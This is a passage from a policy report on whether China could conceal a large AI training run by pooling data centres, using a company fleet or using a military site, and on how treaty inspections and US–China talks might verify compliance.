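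Even then, important details can stay unclear. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. In August, Tech Buzz China was still examining whether DeepSeek had trained the model on them. If this much is unclear about a famous public model, a company could probably keep an unreleased one secret for some time. It would also have fewer technical problems than a pool, since it could use matching chips and software under one management.

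Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a possible closed site in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The military complex southwest of Beijing covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster speculates that it could house a large data centre, with its military role as an explanation for the heavy security.

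Webster says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities at this time", and he calls his review preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to conceal a secret programme, so a lack of evidence would be expected. But it would be equally expected if the complex were only a command centre, which makes the idea very hard to test. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect the complex to replace an existing command centre in Beijing's Western Hills.

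We can infer little from the size of the complex, which covers about 6 million square metres, some 3,000 times the reported area of the Sugon 8000 hall in Zhengzhou. The power supply would be a better test, because the 90-day run would need about 330 to 390 megawatts for computing equipment at Epoch's ratio for Chinese sites. Webster doesn't identify a supply on that scale. He also argues that one large campus would train a model better than several distant ones because of delays between sites. On his reasoning, a closed site would be an alternative to the national pool rather than a way of using it.

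A closed site would also need its own chips. At Epoch's rating for the Ascend 910C, the run would take about 245,000 of these chips, more than a quarter of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. A pool or a company fleet would use chips already installed, so counting chips would give no warning of the run. It might not give much warning of a closed site either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Another 1.12 million were attributed to China but not to a known company.

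The pool's main advantage for secrecy is that it hides who the user is. At a closed military site, observers would immediately suspect a military purpose but might know nothing about the computers inside. The company fleet offers similar cover to the pool with far fewer technical problems, so it is the more likely place for a large run that Beijing did not want to announce. This is an inference from the engineering and the incentives, as there is no documented case in any of the three settings.

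### The size of the run and the observer's question

A state would have less need to pool compute for a smaller run. The table assumes that each run lasts 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed and uses Epoch's ratio of 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Installed capacity | Power for computing equipment | Share of national total, September 2026 | Where it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
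| 10^25 | 3.7 EFLOPS | 7–8 megawatts | 0.1 percent | One average centre in Strider and SCSP's data |
| 10^26 | 37 EFLOPS | 67–78 megawatts | 1.4 percent | One large site |
| 5×10^26 | 184 EFLOPS | 330–390 megawatts | 7 percent | Two of the largest known sites together |
| 5×10^27 | 1,840 EFLOPS | 3.3–3.9 gigawatts | 71 percent | Most of the country's AI chips |

One centre could handle the smallest run, and satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a treaty enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is few enough to examine, even if there are many more now, but far more buildings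 below that size could hold a few thousand chips.

At the other end, a run of 5×10^27 FLOP would cause enough disruption that observers would have a good chance of noticing something was wrong, even if they could not tell which sites were involved.

Pooling distant sites would help most with a run too large for any one known site but small enough to go unnoticed in the national total. That range is already narrow, and it is shifting toward larger runs. Epoch forecasts that VNET's Ulanqab campus could do the 5×10^26 FLOP run alone from the third quarter of 2027. After that, a state would need to pool distant sites only for larger runs, which would make the long-distance links and mixed chips harder to manage.

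How much pooling helps hide a run also depends on what the observer wants to know. An analyst asking whether China has enough chips for a frontier model can judge this reasonably well from chip sales and satellite estimates, and pooling barely affects that. It is much harder to learn whether a particular run is happening this month, but that is true in all three settings. Pooling most hinders an observer who wants to know whose run it is, because the owner of the chips would no longer be a good guide to who is using them.

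Governments may know more than they publish. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, 2026) reports that American agencies had under surveillance an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, whom they suspected of helping to steer Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia says it investigated the smuggling claims and found them false. People briefed on the intelligence said that President Trump learned of it about a year before the story appeared and chose not to act. The surveillance concerned chips and contacts, not what any data centre was computing, but it suggests that a foreign intelligence service could know of a secret run long before the public or another government heard of it.

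## What inspections under an international agreement could add

If China agreed to checks under a treaty, inspectors could enter a data centre, count its chips and compare the computing it does with what the operator had declared. They would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing the work China claims, and that China has no large undeclared sites or collections of chips.

The most detailed account of how such inspections could work is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and four co-authors. It covers computing work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. For declared work, inspectors would check that a model came from the training its developer described and that it meets the agreement's rules, which might require testing whether the model makes weapons of mass destruction easier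 to obtain. To find undeclared work, they would account for the capacity of every known data centre and search for hidden ones.

Inspections under an agreement would help most at known sites, where inspectors can learn about a building's workload, which satellites cannot see. They would help less with finding hidden sites, because a state will not lead inspectors to a site it has hidden.

### Six layers of checks

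Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, and think each could verify compliance alone if fully built.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. At Huawei's Horinger campus, the chips would keep traces of their activity, which inspectors could analyse without seeing the code or the model. Inspectors would learn more from this layer than from any other. But Huawei designs the chips there, so foreign inspectors would need proof that the hardware had no hidden functions. China would want the same proof for Nvidia chips. Checking a finished chip against its published design is an open research problem. Operators might also have to replace older chips.

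*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chips that count their own operations, a related idea, as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. If work began in January 2027, such chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

The second layer is a network tap, a device that intercepts the data passing between chips. Inspectors could use it to check whether the traffic in a hall in Ulanqab matched the declared job. Operators could fit some versions to existing chips, which matters in a network with chips of many makes and generations. Both governments would have to vet the devices, and the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI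 Development* (2024) that engineers could design and test a related device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in under two years. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed both the design of suitable taps and the analysis of the data they collect as unsolved.

The third layer uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a site had done, then re-run a sample of its declared jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all the computing, too little would remain for a secret run.

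The share of a site's computing time that inspectors must account for depends on the size of the run they want to rule out. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which supply about 175 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 35 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for a little over half of the site's time. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 95 percent. Ruling out even the 5×10^26 FLOP run nationwide would mean accounting for about 93 percent of China's AI capacity.

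An operator could claim that missing chip-hours were idle time, which is believable in China. Power meters would test that claim, but they are worse at telling one busy workload from another, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. Inspections would also need trusted clusters, which nobody has built, and better tests for false declarations.

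The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would give staff a private way to report a narrow set of violations. Baker and colleagues consider it ready to use, but its value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A pooled run would involve more staff than a run at one campus. A Chinese technician who reported a state project would take a serious risk, so the programme would need to protect whistleblowers from the state.

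Interviews are the fifth layer. Inspectors could ask a scheduler, a carrier's network engineer and a hall manager about the same three months and compare their answers. This is also fairly simple and has precedents, but a well-prepared liar might deceive them. The sixth layer, national intelligence, may work without the other state's consent, but it is more adversarial and third parties cannot easily check its findings. Under a treaty, a government with a tip about one building could ask for a visit.

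Baker and colleagues judge that the verification layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances much further. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on visits and interviews. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

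### The network's records as declarations

Inspections would probably start from a declaration listing China's data centres, chips and large jobs. Chinese ministries already collect much of this through their censuses, and the scheduling records of the National Data Administration's trial platform could show where each customer's job went.

Billing records would help too. Ansari rates the data that cloud companies already keep, such as chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network layout, as usable for monitoring now. The main weakness is that each company has data only on its own customers. A national platform that collects reports from many owners could partly fix this, giving China a better starting inventory than a country where each provider keeps separate records. That inventory would not cover machines that a company or the army runs for itself outside the platform.

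The inspected state produces the records, which weakens them as evidence. It runs the platforms and owns the largest carriers, so it could leave out a site or describe a job falsely. Faking the records consistently would take some effort, because the data centre, the carrier and the customer may each hold their own version, but a state could do this at sites it controls.

Records kept honestly would also be inadequate at first, because the gap between the two official totals for June 2026 is larger than the capacity that the 5×10^26 FLOP run would need. Inspectors would have to resolve such differences site by site before they could conclude anything from a hall missing from the records.

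An independent check would start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding covert sites, which may be hard to detect, because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They would then compare the national count with production and import records. In China this would require access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and smuggled chips would still be missing from those records. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

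Inspectors would also need to choose which sites to visit and which jobs to re-run, since an operator could prepare for a fixed list. Ansari argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies in nuclear inspections. At a Chinese data centre, a sealed power meter could keep its own log alongside the reports the operator sends to the state platform. If someone later changed the reports, the log would no longer match them.

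Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include chips in sensitive military data centres, and that an honest state must still be able to convince its rivals that it has no significant untracked computing. The complex southwest of Beijing that Webster wrote about would raise this problem immediately. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would interrupt much more work at a busy campus than at the many Chinese centres whose older chips have few customers.

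China would presumably demand the same access to American data centres. In January 2025, the United States revoked its own order requiring reports on large training runs and clusters.

### Why size limits are under strain

Most existing and proposed rules use a size limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or 100 EFLOPS. Barnett describes a treaty that would ban training above a set size and move all but small groups of chips into monitored data centres.

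A limit on cluster size works if a large run needs a large cluster. If developers can spread the run over many sites, each site may fall below the limit. A limit on the run itself still applies in law, but the operator of one site cannot tell how much computing the other sites have contributed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from modelling that advances in distributed training could let a determined developer carry out large runs on clusters too small to fall under size-based rules.

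China's census covers much smaller sites, because its 100-rack threshold is roughly 500 times lower than the American one was. If the returns were truthful, inspectors would already have a list of the small centres that a size limit might miss.

Pooling is only part of the problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years. A single average Chinese centre could then train it in roughly three months.

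Rahman proposes whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration limits that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Barnett also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. Governments could lower the size limit too, but they would then have to inspect many more buildings. Barnett also suggests having internet providers look for suspicious traffic or giving the search to intelligence agencies. Relying on providers would be weak in China, where the carriers that run the long-distance fibre would be reporting on their owner, the state, so foreign inspectors would want their own measurements.

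Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips instead. Small groups of chips would keep fast links among themselves, but each group's link to the outside would be too slow for efficient joint training, though fast enough to send a chatbot's replies. Inspectors would need physical access but not the operator's code. The method would suit halls built for inference but conflict with Liu Yunjie's plan to join the country's centres into one supercomputer, so China would have to choose between the two at each site.

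Rahman, Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed strict international limits on AI training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. But Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, also treat large, decentralised collections of chips as something inspectors would have to rule out.

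### Where the US–China talks stand

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly proposed inspecting data centres. On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out chip export controls.

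After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, the two governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

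Specialists expected modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two sides would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The governments would use such a channel to report accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign website, not to disclose what their data centres are computing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

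Bessent set out the agenda for the next meeting on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, alongside the alert channel. He did not mention data centres, chip counts or inspectors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing.

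In a television interview, Bessent described a more specific understanding that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking this promise would differ from checking a training run because it concerns how commanders use a finished model.

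Data-centre verification is therefore not on the public agenda. Neither government has published a full agenda, so they could be discussing it privately. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised the lack of clear public objectives for the dialogue, apparently referring to China's. This lack leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

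The choice of negotiators would also matter. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 AI meeting in Geneva as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Delegations mismatched in this way would struggle to agree on how to meter a data hall.

Access to American chips could give China a reason to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States might replace some of its broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. But the United States tightened its rules on 16 November, restricting Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and China objected. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence, as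 it tries to build its own supply. If he is right, an offer of more American chips may now matter less to China, unless it includes better ones. Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
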